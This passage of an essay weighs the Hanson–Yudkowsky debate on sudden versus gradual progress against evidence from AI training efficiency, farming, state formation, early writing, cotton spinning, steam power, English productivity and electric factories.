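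Better data may have mattered as much as better designs. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch's best guess, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested whether data could explain the gains by training small models with different combinations of designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

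This conflicts less with the importance of the transformer than it seems, because even the oldest design in the comparison, GPT-2, was a transformer. The result fits the guess in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the learning method consist of the transformer and perhaps a further tenfold improvement since 2018. Patel and Han add that the gains from data may be smaller in large models, and that many design changes were valuable because they made it possible to train large models at all.

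Much of the work on data consists of filtering text, training a model on the result and checking whether it does better, which is closer to a patient search than to an insight. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that if developers have to pay experts to cover every area of human skill, their systems still lack some essential ability to learn, and the method seems unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about Cyc.

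Small ideas can also add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard fastest. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the winning methods are about 30 times as efficient as those of 2019, or 1.6 times better each year. Unlike the transformer, none of the ideas behind them clearly becomes more powerful with scale.

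The contest has a second track for a medium-sized model, where most records beat the previous one only slightly. Gundlach takes this as evidence that a few great algorithms drive progress, but it seems to support the opposite view at least as well, since a 30-fold gain without an invention comparable to the transformer is substantial. The medium track also had one very large improvement, when a contestant adopted ideas others had developed for the small model. Someone watching only that track might have mistaken a batch of small improvements for one great insight.

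### Does the discoverer keep the lead?

Yudkowsky wrote that AI programmers who have insights into intelligence "may acquire discontinuous advantages" over those who lack them. The size of the advantage depends on how soon somebody else has the same insight.

In the example with 1,000 problems, suppose one team finds the insight while ten others are still looking, each with a 5% chance of finding it in any year. On average, the second team will find it about two years later. By then the first team will have solved 200 problems, which would have taken 20 years by the old method. With only one rival, the average wait is about 20 years, and the first team will have solved all 1,000 problems in half that time. Even a short lead can be valuable, but one team is likely to solve every problem before a rival finds the insight only if few others are looking in the right place.

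Calculus itself had two discoverers. Newton worked out its main ideas in 1665 and 1666 but kept them largely to himself. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz arrived at his own version about nine years later and published it in 1684. Despite Newton's head start, mathematicians in continental Europe, who took up Leibniz's more convenient notation, developed the subject faster than the British did for much of the following century.

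The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that simultaneous independent discovery is the normal pattern in science. Once the necessary background knowledge exists and enough people care about a problem, several of them are likely to solve it independently. Many such cases may go unrecorded, because scientists who learn that someone has beaten them to a discovery often drop the work without publishing it. But a list of simultaneous discoveries can make similar ideas look identical, and Newton and Leibniz did not think about calculus in quite the same way. A second discoverer also doesn't always come soon. Nine years would be a very long lead in AI, where DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

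Google's researchers published the transformer, so secrecy played no part in its success. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, whoever could afford the most compute benefited most, and a small laboratory with the same knowledge gained much less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise note that progress in algorithms has depended on continued growth in compute. An idea that benefits more from scale can also look ordinary in a small experiment, so its discoverer might pass it over and leave a richer rival to find out what it can do.

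## Farming, specialization and writing

People who gather wild grain will almost certainly notice that spilled seeds grow into new plants. Yet humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of the past 200,000 years, so farming must have needed more than that one insight. Hanson and Yudkowsky both treated farming as a turning point. Hanson focused on how much faster the economy grew afterwards, and Yudkowsky on the inventions that farming made possible.

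### Two accounts of farming

Yudkowsky saw farming as the start of a cascade. Humans who could already talk and plan ahead worked out that sowing seeds would feed them months later, and they told their friends and children. Some regions went from well-fed foragers to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers. Once farmers grew more than they ate, tax collectors took the surplus, which supported governments, cities and full-time specialists, and people in the cities invented writing. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he described a slightly different route, in which farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing.

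He thought specialists and writing did more than population growth to speed up history. He suspected that replacing one forager who ponders a problem with a hundred farmers who occasionally ponder it was a smaller step than replacing those farmers with one person who thinks about it for a lifetime.

Hanson thought farming came about gradually, as people learned more about managing plants and animals, until they knew enough to live off the plants near one place instead of constantly moving. He did not insist on the details, and used "farming" to mean whatever happened at about that time to make growth roughly a hundred times faster.

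Hanson and Yudkowsky misread each other. In June 2008 Hanson took Yudkowsky's theory to imply that writing had caused farming. He objected that few early farmers could write and that what people wrote didn't help farming much. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought of farming when he listed the major innovations, and he set out the sequence above, in which writing comes last. In November Hanson again argued that writing was unlikely to be the main cause of the faster growth, although Yudkowsky had claimed only that it mattered more for accumulating new designs.

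Yudkowsky supposed that farming interested Hanson because it made the economy about a hundred times larger, but Hanson meant that it made the economy grow a hundred times faster. Hanson estimated that the economy doubled every 909 years in the farming era. At that rate, it takes about 6,000 years to grow a hundredfold.

### Hanson's growth modes

The figure comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which divides human history into three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own steady doubling time. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from the economist Brad De Long. For early periods, De Long had calculated output from population, using a simple relation between population growth and income per person, so the early part of the series is in effect a record of population.

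| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152× | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 246× | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144× | AD 2020 |

The top row tracks the largest animal brains instead of output, and Hanson included it only for comparison. To join one mode to the next, he used the formula

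total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is the old mode, y is the new one and a controls how they interact. If a is 1, they simply add up, so two modes of 100 units each make 200. For hunting and farming the best fit was 2.4, which gives only 133. This makes sense if the two competed for the same land and labour, and it produces a fairly sharp switch. For farming and industry the best fit was 0.094, which gives about 160,000. That total is too large to take literally, but it means that the formula treats farming and industry as strong complements and the change between them as slow. The model has the world only about halfway into the industrial mode in 2020, which is why its 6.3 years is so much shorter than the 15 years Hanson usually gave for the modern economy.

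The fitted curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for a single hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three, so we would expect a closer fit even if history had no distinct modes.

Hanson forecast the next mode's doubling time by dividing 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups, which gave between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The arrival date was much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

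He also checked what his method would have predicted in 1900. His preferred formula gave 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while the actual figure was 37-fold. A plain sum of four exponentials came much closer, at 35-fold, but one of its terms had no obvious historical meaning.

The preferred formula has also fit poorly since then. It implies that world output should now be growing by nearly 6% a year, about twice the actual rate. If we use the observed doubling time of 15 years instead of 6.3, industry sped up growth by a factor of 61 rather than 144, and the three speed-ups look less alike.

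### A curve without a cause

Yudkowsky called Hanson's series of modes "pure phenomenology", meaning that it describes what happened without explaining it. He thought people could safely extend such a curve only while its causes stayed the same. House prices, for example, had risen for years and then fallen, even without a deep change in how the housing market works. Computer chips had improved at a steady pace, but under human engineers thinking at human speed. He would expect that pace to change if minds a million times faster took over the work.

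Yudkowsky also objected to putting human brains, farming, industry and future AI in one category. Someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people, or because of what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second kind of reasoning works for something nobody has seen before, and he thought a self-improving AI would be unprecedented.

Hanson answered that all reasoning leaves out some details, but that it should keep the relevant ones. A hammer's colour doesn't affect how hard it is for a carpenter to carry, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing a hammer to hang on the wall. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts he took from growth economics, while Yudkowsky had mostly worked out his own.

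In June, Hanson had tried to test Yudkowsky's theory. He reasoned that if changes to the process of invention matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three speed-ups looked similar in size. Yudkowsky replied in November that he had never meant this, because an ordinary invention can have an enormous effect if it opens up a rich new search neighbourhood. This answer is consistent, but it also means that growth rates can hardly be evidence against his theory. Hanson had limited confidence in his own series, and put the chance that it would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

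Hanson's demand that theories connect to the historical record is reasonable, but the record for this period is very sparse. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, as Open Philanthropy notes, but most early societies left no comparable records. Even for the Americas just before Columbus, population estimates have ranged from a few million to 100 million.

Only two of Hanson's 54 figures are for dates before 10,000 BC: a population of about 10,000 two million years ago and one of half a million around 750,000 BC. They imply a doubling time of 221,000 years, almost exactly his figure for the hunting mode. An error of a factor of three in either would matter little, as he told a reader who raised the problem. However, two points cannot show that growth was steady, because the population might have boomed and crashed many times between them.

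With so few points, it is also hard to tell separate modes from one continuous acceleration. A comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* covers both possibilities with one equation:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady, as it is within each of Hanson's modes. If B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, as in Kremer's basic population model, and farming needn't have been a break. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* similarly proposes that one feedback loop between population and innovation drove most of the accelerations from foragers to industry, with fossil fuels adding power at the end.

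### Did growth speed up with farming?

Radiocarbon dating offers a more direct test, because larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and other datable material. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. After correcting for the loss of older material, they found that the population grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. Published estimates were about the same for Europe, where people were farming or taking it up, and for Australia.

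At 0.04% a year, a population doubles in about 1,700 years, so these foragers multiplied about half as fast as people in Hanson's farming mode but some 130 times faster than those in his hunting mode. If so, most of the speed-up came from something that foragers and farmers shared. Zahid and colleagues suggest human biology or the climate, which became warmer and steadier about 12,000 years ago. The average growth rate before then must have been lower, because at 0.04% a year only a few people 50,000 years ago would have become a billion by 1800.

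In cemeteries, however, the share of young skeletons rises after farming arrives, which suggests more births, according to *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports one estimate for the Levant in which the average number of births per woman rose from 4.5 to 10.

The two findings are compatible if more children also died. Zahid and colleagues calculate that foragers needed about 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04% a year, and that 4.15 would have doubled the rate, so even a small lasting gap between births and deaths would have been clearly visible in the growth rate. *A model of long-term population growth* describes a burst of growth in many regions that took up farming, followed within a few centuries by a return towards balance between births and deaths. In that case, farming would have caused a jump in population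 without a lasting change in its growth rate.

Such a jump would have to be fairly modest to fit the radiocarbon evidence, unless later crashes cancelled it out. A hundredfold jump at any time in a 7,000-year period would add about 0.066 percentage points to average yearly growth, which is more than the entire measured rate.

Population growth rates estimated from radiocarbon dates are open to question. *Population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* examines why they differ so much from the rates of recent foragers, whom researchers could count. Part of the answer may be that averages over thousands of years hide booms and crashes. In Wyoming and Colorado, the population sometimes rose or fell more than ten times as fast as its long-term trend.

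Genetic evidence hasn't settled the matter. Miller, Manica and Amos used DNA from more than 1,700 people to look for past changes in population size (*Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, 2018). Most of the changes they found were much older than farming, but migration and mixing can produce similar genetic patterns. The researchers also accept that archaeology shows large population increases with farming, so their method may have missed those increases.

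The best evidence for a speed-up dates from around 4800 BC, more than 4,000 years after people in the Middle East began growing crops. In the figures in *Global population*, the world population doubles about every 6,200 years before 4800 BC and about every 1,000 years afterwards. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* likewise finds the explosive potential of farming hard to detect until the middle of the period since the last ice age. Both fit Hanson's date of 4856 BC. The speed-up may have depended on better crops, more animals and the spread of farming to new land.

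It is also unclear whether population growth helped cause farming, as the idea of a critical scale would suggest. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that the population of eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing quickly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before people there domesticated plants. Skeletons from Europe suggest instead that growth followed farming. But Europeans got farming from the Middle East, so the skeletons provide little evidence about what leads people to invent it.

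### How sudden is sudden?

On Hanson's curve, the growth rate rose from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the hunting and farming rates in about 2,400 years, from around 6060 BC to 3650 BC. This is only about 1% of the time the population had previously taken to double, but it is nearly a hundred human generations. Even at the full farming rate, the world's population would have grown by about 4% over a 50-year lifetime.

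Hanson's later *Testing My Growth Model* describes a much slower change, in which growth accelerates smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cites a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that contained many objects typical of much later sites, which suggests that farming villages had much earlier origins. Such a gradual change is hard to reconcile with the sharp switch in his fitted formula. The change takes about 40 times as long in the later account as in the formula, and the population data are too sparse to show which is right.

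AI Impacts' method of counting in years makes the jump look very large in either version. The first doubling at the farming rate took 909 years, but it would have taken 224,000 at the hunting rate. Anyone who estimated the population only at the start and end of that doubling would therefore report a discontinuity of about 223,000 years, even though people alive at the time might not have noticed anything unusual.

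### Grain, taxes and states

In Yudkowsky's account, surplus food then led to governments, cities and specialists. If each farm grows 10% more than the household eats, ten farms can support one household of potters or priests. But for most of history, extra food seems to have led to population growth, which used up the surplus. Foragers also became more productive over time, yet they stayed in small groups without rulers.

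Mayshar, Moav and colleagues (2019), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that the rise of states depended more on the kind of crop people grew than on the amount. Farmers have to harvest wheat or barley within a short period and store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain away. Cassava can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. A village could therefore grow plenty of cassava without a state forming to tax it.

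In this account, taxation creates the surplus. Suppose 100 farmers grow just enough for 100 people, and a ruler starts taking some of the grain. The number of farmers falls, but each remaining farmer has more land. Eighty farmers might then grow enough to feed themselves and ten soldiers and officials.

Mayshar and colleagues tested whether growing cereals leads to hierarchy, using records of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies. Because a state might force its people to grow grain, which would make grain an effect of hierarchy rather than a cause, they also considered which crops would grow best on each society's land. They found that growing cereals led to more levels of authority, but more productive land did not. Societies that lived on roots and tubers had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm at all. When crops crossed the Atlantic after 1492, hierarchy likewise increased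 where the new crops gave cereals a greater advantage over roots, but not where they only made the land more productive.

These results don't prove that taxation was the reason. Stored grain also needs guards, and villages may have wanted leaders to manage shared granaries. *The Origins of States* describes a rival explanation, in which states arose where poorer land surrounded a fertile area, as in the Nile valley. This was presumably because farmers there had no good land to escape to.

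Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, tried to establish what came first. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how readily each trait had appeared with and without the others. States developed only in societies that already grew grain. Intensive farming, which uses methods such as irrigation, made states about twice as likely to appear, but having a state made a society about six times as likely to take up intensive farming. This suggests large surpluses were more often a result of states than a cause.

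Fourteen of the 90 states with crop data were exceptions, living mainly on something other than grain. Most of these were in tropical Africa, and Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and states within that region's largest language family. Their method also treats traits as inherited from parent cultures, although neighbouring cultures often copy one another.

Settled life may not have needed grain. Scott writes in *Against the Grain* that the earliest large settlements grew up in wetlands and relied mainly on wild food there. Yudkowsky's order of events therefore needs some changes, but he was right to include tax collection.

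### From accounts to writing

The oldest known writing comes from the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, in what is now Iraq, and dates from about 3300 BC, some 6,000 years after people in the region began to farm. Most of the early tablets record quantities of grain, animals, other goods and labour. Many of the others are word lists, which scribes probably copied to learn the signs. This is strong evidence that writing there grew out of accounting.

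The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat proposed that writing developed in steps. From about 8000 BC, people in the Middle East made small clay tokens such as cones, balls and discs, which she thought they used to count grain and livestock. In the fourth millennium BC, some people began to seal tokens inside hollow clay balls, first pressing them into the outside to show what the ball contained. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, so a flat tablet with the same marks could replace the ball.

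This would be a good example of a cascade, because each step solves a problem that the previous one created. But it explains written numbers better than written words, since few tokens clearly match the later signs for goods. In 2024 Kathryn Kelley, Mattia Cartolano and Silvia Ferrara traced some of those signs to designs on cylinder seals, which officials and traders rolled across wet clay to mark goods. These designs were related to the transport of jars and cloth.

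Whichever route is right, people used tokens for more than 4,000 years without developing writing. They probably lacked an institution large enough to need better records. Opie and Atkinson's results fit this explanation. Of the 30 societies that raised taxes, 12 had writing, compared with 5 of the 53 that didn't raise taxes. In their model, writing appeared only in societies that already taxed, which implies that those five societies, or their ancestors, once had taxes and lost them. With so few societies, this is only moderate evidence, but it favours Yudkowsky's June explanation, the tax collector, over his November one, traders' debts.

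It is much harder to say whether writing and specialists then sped up invention. Hanson's growth rate had almost reached its farming level before writing appeared at Uruk, so he was right that writing did not cause that speed-up. His curve also shows no further acceleration for thousands of years. Yudkowsky could answer that output is the wrong measure, but nobody has a count of designs to use instead. Hanson thought specialization was a more promising cause of faster growth than writing, though still hard to see in the evidence. One reader of the debate noted that nomads, who were few and not very specialized, seem to have contributed riding, saddles and stirrups.

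### Farming and writing elsewhere

People began domesticating plants and animals in about a dozen separate places, according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*. This makes farming very different from the human brain, which developed through a long chain of improvements in only one lineage. If farming had depended on a single lucky discovery, we would not expect so many peoples to make that discovery independently within a few thousand years, after such a long time without farming.

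The end of the ice age is an obvious shared cause. But there is no sign of farming from the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago, so a good climate was probably not enough. People may also have needed the tools and knowledge of plants they had built up since then, as Hanson's account suggests. It is less clear that they needed a particular population size, because farming began in regions with very different numbers of people.

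Writing arose independently in far fewer places than farming did: Mesopotamia, China, Central America and perhaps Egypt. In the first three, it appeared at least 5,000 years after farming began. The long delay in each suggests a series of slow steps more than one stroke of luck, though three cases are not many. Writing may have served different purposes in different places. The oldest surviving Chinese texts record questions to ancestors and gods, and early Central American inscriptions deal largely with dates and rulers, although any accounts kept on bamboo or bark would have rotted away.

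The later links were not inevitable either. The Inca ran a large empire and taxed their subjects' labour, but kept their records on knotted strings. People in the highlands of New Guinea were growing bananas and probably taro more than 6,000 years ago, but the region still had neither states nor writing when Europeans arrived.

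## The Industrial Revolution and electrification

Historians usually date Britain's Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1830. They can test explanations for it much more closely than explanations for farming or writing, because they can consult factory returns, wage books and newspaper advertisements. Some machines improved enormously in those decades, but national productivity rose only a little faster than before.

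### Cotton

Spinning turns loose fibres into yarn, and weaving turns yarn into cloth. The traditional story, which The Economic Historian's *A Myth of Machines* retells, begins with weaving. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which carried thread across a loom more quickly. William Radcliffe wrote in 1828 that a weaver with a flying shuttle needed as much yarn as five to eight people could spin. The shortage of yarn encouraged inventors to look for faster ways to spin. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s, Richard Arkwright the water frame a few years later, and Samuel Crompton the mule in about 1779.

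This looks like a cascade, but it differs from the one in which an oven makes bread possible. Looms and spinning machines are complements, so a faster loom makes a better spinning machine more valuable and gives more people a reason to look for one, but it doesn't make one easier to design. In Yudkowsky's terms, the shuttle would have added resources to the search without changing the slope.

The claim that the flying shuttle led to the spinning jenny is also weak. Lancashire weavers hardly used the shuttle for cotton before Hargreaves invented the jenny, and it gave little help to those who did, because most cotton cloth was narrow.

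The later links are stronger. The jenny alternated between stretching the fibres and winding up the finished yarn, and it made soft yarn for the threads that run across a cloth. The water frame did both jobs at once and made tighter yarn for the lengthwise threads. Crompton's mule combined the frame's rollers with the jenny's back-and-forth motion and could make both kinds. This link passes the test for a cascade because Crompton could not have combined the two methods before both existed.

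Weaving did influence spinning later. In 1832 the Scottish mill manager James Montgomery reported that power looms had increased the demand for coarse yarn, which had turned spinners' attention back to the throstle, an improved water frame.

The historian Stanley Chapman estimated how much labour it took to spin 100 pounds of cotton.

| Method | Hours of labour per 100 pounds |
|---|---|
| Indian hand spinning, 18th century | over 50,000 |
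| Crompton's mule, 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles, about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule, about 1795 | 300 |
| Roberts's automatic mule, about 1825 | 135 |

On these figures, the first mule needed 25 times less labour than hand spinning. Over the next 45 years, improvements reduced the labour by another factor of 15, halving it roughly every 12 years. The move from hand spinning to the first mule therefore equalled about 54 years of progress at the later pace.

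Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) conclude in *After the great inventions* that historians have overstated the gains from the first spinning machines, and that later improvements to them achieved more. They collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements from 1780 to 1835, which mention sales of more than 20,000 spinning machines. These show that the machines, especially mules, came to have many more spindles. They also became faster and needed fewer workers.

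If Chapman's figures for the mules are right, the later gains can exceed the first one only if hand spinning took less than about 30,000 hours. That is quite possible, at least for ordinary yarn, because Chapman's figure of 50,000 is for Indian spinners, and fine yarn takes far longer to spin than the coarse yarn that many Lancashire women made. So the two accounts may differ mainly in what they compare the first machines with.

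The importance of later improvements fits Hanson's argument, in his debate with Yudkowsky, that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. He said the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

The whole industry also grew quickly. Maw and colleagues cite contemporary estimates that cotton spinners had about 350,000 machine spindles in 1784 and 2.4 million in 1789, so the number doubled in less than two years. The next doubling took more than twenty. Growth in the 1780s was probably less extreme, because the 1784 figure covers only England and the estimates come from different people. Output also rose quickly. According to *A History of Western Society*, the new machines of 1790 made ten times as much cotton yarn as the country had produced in 1770, or about 12% growth a year.

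### Steam, coal and iron

Hanson described one tool as "aiding" another if people use the first to improve the second. When several tools aid one another strongly in a short loop, they can all improve quickly. He called this a storm of mutual improvement and thought that such storms usually ended soon. In his view, no more than three in human history lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

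Steam engines, coal mines and ironworks formed a loop of this kind. Engines pumped water out of the mines, which supplied the coal the engines burned. Ironworks used coal to make iron for engines, and engines blew air into the furnaces. The ironmaster John Wilkinson bored accurate cylinders for James Watt's improved engine, and in 1776 he installed one of the first Watt engines at his own ironworks.

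A rough calculation shows how strong the fuel part of the loop was. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), reports that engines before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per year, but the figure makes sense only per hour. At that hourly rate, a ton of coal could lift about 330 tons of water 200 feet. If ten tons of water seep into a mine for every ton of coal the miners dig, the engine burns only one of every 33 tons mined to keep the mine dry.

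The loop's multiplication factor would be about 33 if measured in coal alone, far above the threshold of 1. But a loop can grow only as fast as its scarcest input allows, and mine owners ran short of miners, customers and money for new shafts long before they ran short of fuel. Coal output therefore did not grow 33-fold each time the miners refuelled the engine.

Coal mine owners also had little reason to want a better engine, because their fuel was cheap. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal instead of 30, but in this example switching to it would save less than 2% of the mine's output. Many collieries kept their old engines for decades. Some of the most important improvements came from Cornwall, where tin mines had to bring in expensive coal and engineers pioneered high-pressure steam. The loop therefore depended on customers outside it to improve the steam engine.

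Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain by adding two contributions. The first comes from using more steam power, and equals the growth of steam power per worker multiplied by steam's share of national income. The second comes from steam power becoming cheaper.

| Period | Yearly growth of steam power per worker | Steam engines' share of income | Steam's yearly contribution to growth, including railways |
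|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.21 |

The second and third columns leave out railways, which made up most of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870.

Steam power per worker doubled every 14 to 18 years throughout the Industrial Revolution, with no sudden jump. It had little effect on the economy at first because there was so little of it. In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, British steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower, the same as waterwheels. As steam's share of the economy increased, the same growth rate had a larger effect.

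Even at its peak, steam added less to growth than computers did in the United States between 1974 and 1990. Crafts estimates that computing and communications equipment contributed 0.68 percentage points a year in that period, yet economists at the time complained that they could not see computers in the productivity statistics.

Crafts did not count wider benefits, such as the savings factories made by moving closer together, but these were probably small before 1850. Inventors designed all the major textile machines for other sources of power, so cotton's early cascade owed little to steam. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), concludes that steam had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention, once high-pressure engines became common.

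### English productivity since 1250

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for the start of productivity growth in England using wages and population. When land is scarce, each extra worker adds less to output, so wages tend to fall as the population grows. In their simplest model, the real wage is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is land, L is the number of workers and α measures how much the scarcity of land matters. If α were 0.5, halving the population would raise wages by 41% without any improvement in technology. If the population then returned to its old level but wages stayed 10% higher than before, productivity would have risen by 10%.

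Plague provides a way to estimate α. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, largely because of the Black Death and later epidemics, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, as one would expect if productivity had hardly changed. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level expected from the earlier relationship between population and wages.

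Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590, then grew by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity takes about 350 years to double at 2% a decade and about 142 years at 5%. Anyone living through this acceleration would have found it hard to notice in the country's overall productivity.

When growth began is more certain than how much it later sped up. A 2021 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. A draft by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) put it at 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. All three versions agree that productivity growth began in 1600.

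One reason for the uncertainty is that land became less important to production after 1760. An economy that gets its energy from firewood and horses needs woods and pasture, but one that burns coal can produce more without using much more land. Land rents rose only modestly after 1760, even though the population and the amount of equipment were growing very fast, which suggests that land became less important quickly. If Bouscasse and colleagues ignore this change, they find a much larger break in productivity in 1810. Part of the apparent jump in technology was therefore a decline in the economy's dependence on land. This supports coal as an explanation, although before 1830 people probably gained more from burning it for heat than in engines.

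Economists disagree about how much English productivity grew before 1850. Gregory Clark's estimates imply that it was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose 96% between 1500 and 1850, and Robert Allen finds a rise of 162% over the same period in farming alone. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that employers paid workers what they added to output, and concede that this is a strong assumption for the Middle Ages.

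The slow national figures are consistent with the leap in cotton, because most people did not work in cotton. If spinning makes up 1% of an economy and its productivity doubles every ten years, or grows about 7% a year, productivity in the whole economy rises by 0.07% a year. If spinning grew to 10% of the economy, the same pace would add 0.7% a year. An invention can therefore transform one process decades before it has much effect on national productivity.

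New technology could still be the main cause of faster growth. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, finds that new technology explains the entire acceleration in output per worker if one also counts investment in the machines that used it. But steam's share was so small that many technologies had to contribute.

### Knowledge, wages and specialists

The economic historian Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining what sustained growth requires. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. A brewer who understands fermentation can rule out most bad ideas in advance, while one who has only a good recipe has to try changes almost blindly. In Mokyr's account, eighteenth-century Britain had more people who wanted to know why things worked, more skilled crasftmen who could turn those explanations into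 machines, and institutions that gave people better reasons to try.

This is close to insight in Yudkowsky's sense, and it also helps explain why growth continued. Earlier societies had invented remarkable machines, but progress then tended to fade. Mokyr thinks a stream of smaller improvements kept it going in Britain.

Robert Allen puts more weight on prices. British wages were high, while coal and capital were cheap, so machines that replaced labour were more profitable in Britain than elsewhere. Suppose a machine costs 100 shillings and saves 60 days of work a year. If workers earn a shilling a day, it pays for itself in 20 months. If they earn half a shilling, it takes 40 months. The same idea could therefore be worth developing in one country but hardly worth it in another. Once British mechanics had improved such a machine enough, it would become profitable in low-wage countries too.

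The spinning jenny is one of Allen's main examples, but he had only six estimates of real spinning wages in England between 1580 and 1767, and none was for spinning cotton in Lancashire. High wages also can't explain why nobody thought of the jenny earlier in places where yarn was expensive. Imbert de St Paul, a French inspector of manufactures who saw one at work in 1777, found it so simple that he was astonished nobody in France had guessed the secret. But his reaction is only weak evidence that coming up with the idea was the obstacle, because many good designs seem simple afterwards.

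The history of steam power is difficult to reconcile with a purely scientific version of Mokyr's account. Engineers in Cornwall were already using high-pressure steam in the early nineteenth century, but physicists could not fully explain its advantages until the theory of heat advanced around 1850. The explanation then encouraged much greater efforts to raise the pressure, which sped up later improvements.

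Hanson guessed that networks of specialists mattered more than scientific thinking. If thousands of mechanics, mill owners and instrument makers share what they learn, each can build on improvements that others have found by trial and error. The history of the spinning mule fits this guess well. It is harder to use as evidence against Mokyr's account, because his "useful knowledge" includes what craftsmen knew and depends on people sharing it.

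Productivity growth began in 1600, some 165 years before the spinning jenny, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that begins with the machines. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at changes slightly before 1600, including the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, wider trade, and printing with the literacy it encouraged. Printing and literacy would support both Mokyr's case and Hanson's, since books preserve explanations and connect specialists. But wage and population data are not enough to determine which of these changes mattered most.

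### The electric factory

Electric power is a better example of science as insight. In 1831 Michael Faraday discovered that moving a magnet near a wire can make a current flow. Dynamos use this principle to turn motion into electricity. Power stations began supplying electricity for lighting in the early 1880s, and factories could soon buy electric motors.

Yet productivity in American manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), when many economists were disappointed with computers. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), it rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80%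 in 1929.

For about three decades before the surge, manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it rose by 76%, or about 5.8% a year. At 1% a year, the same gain would have taken 57 years, so a data series with figures only for 1919 and 1929 would show a discontinuity of at least 47 years. With yearly figures, each year's gain would be less than five years ahead of the old trend, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

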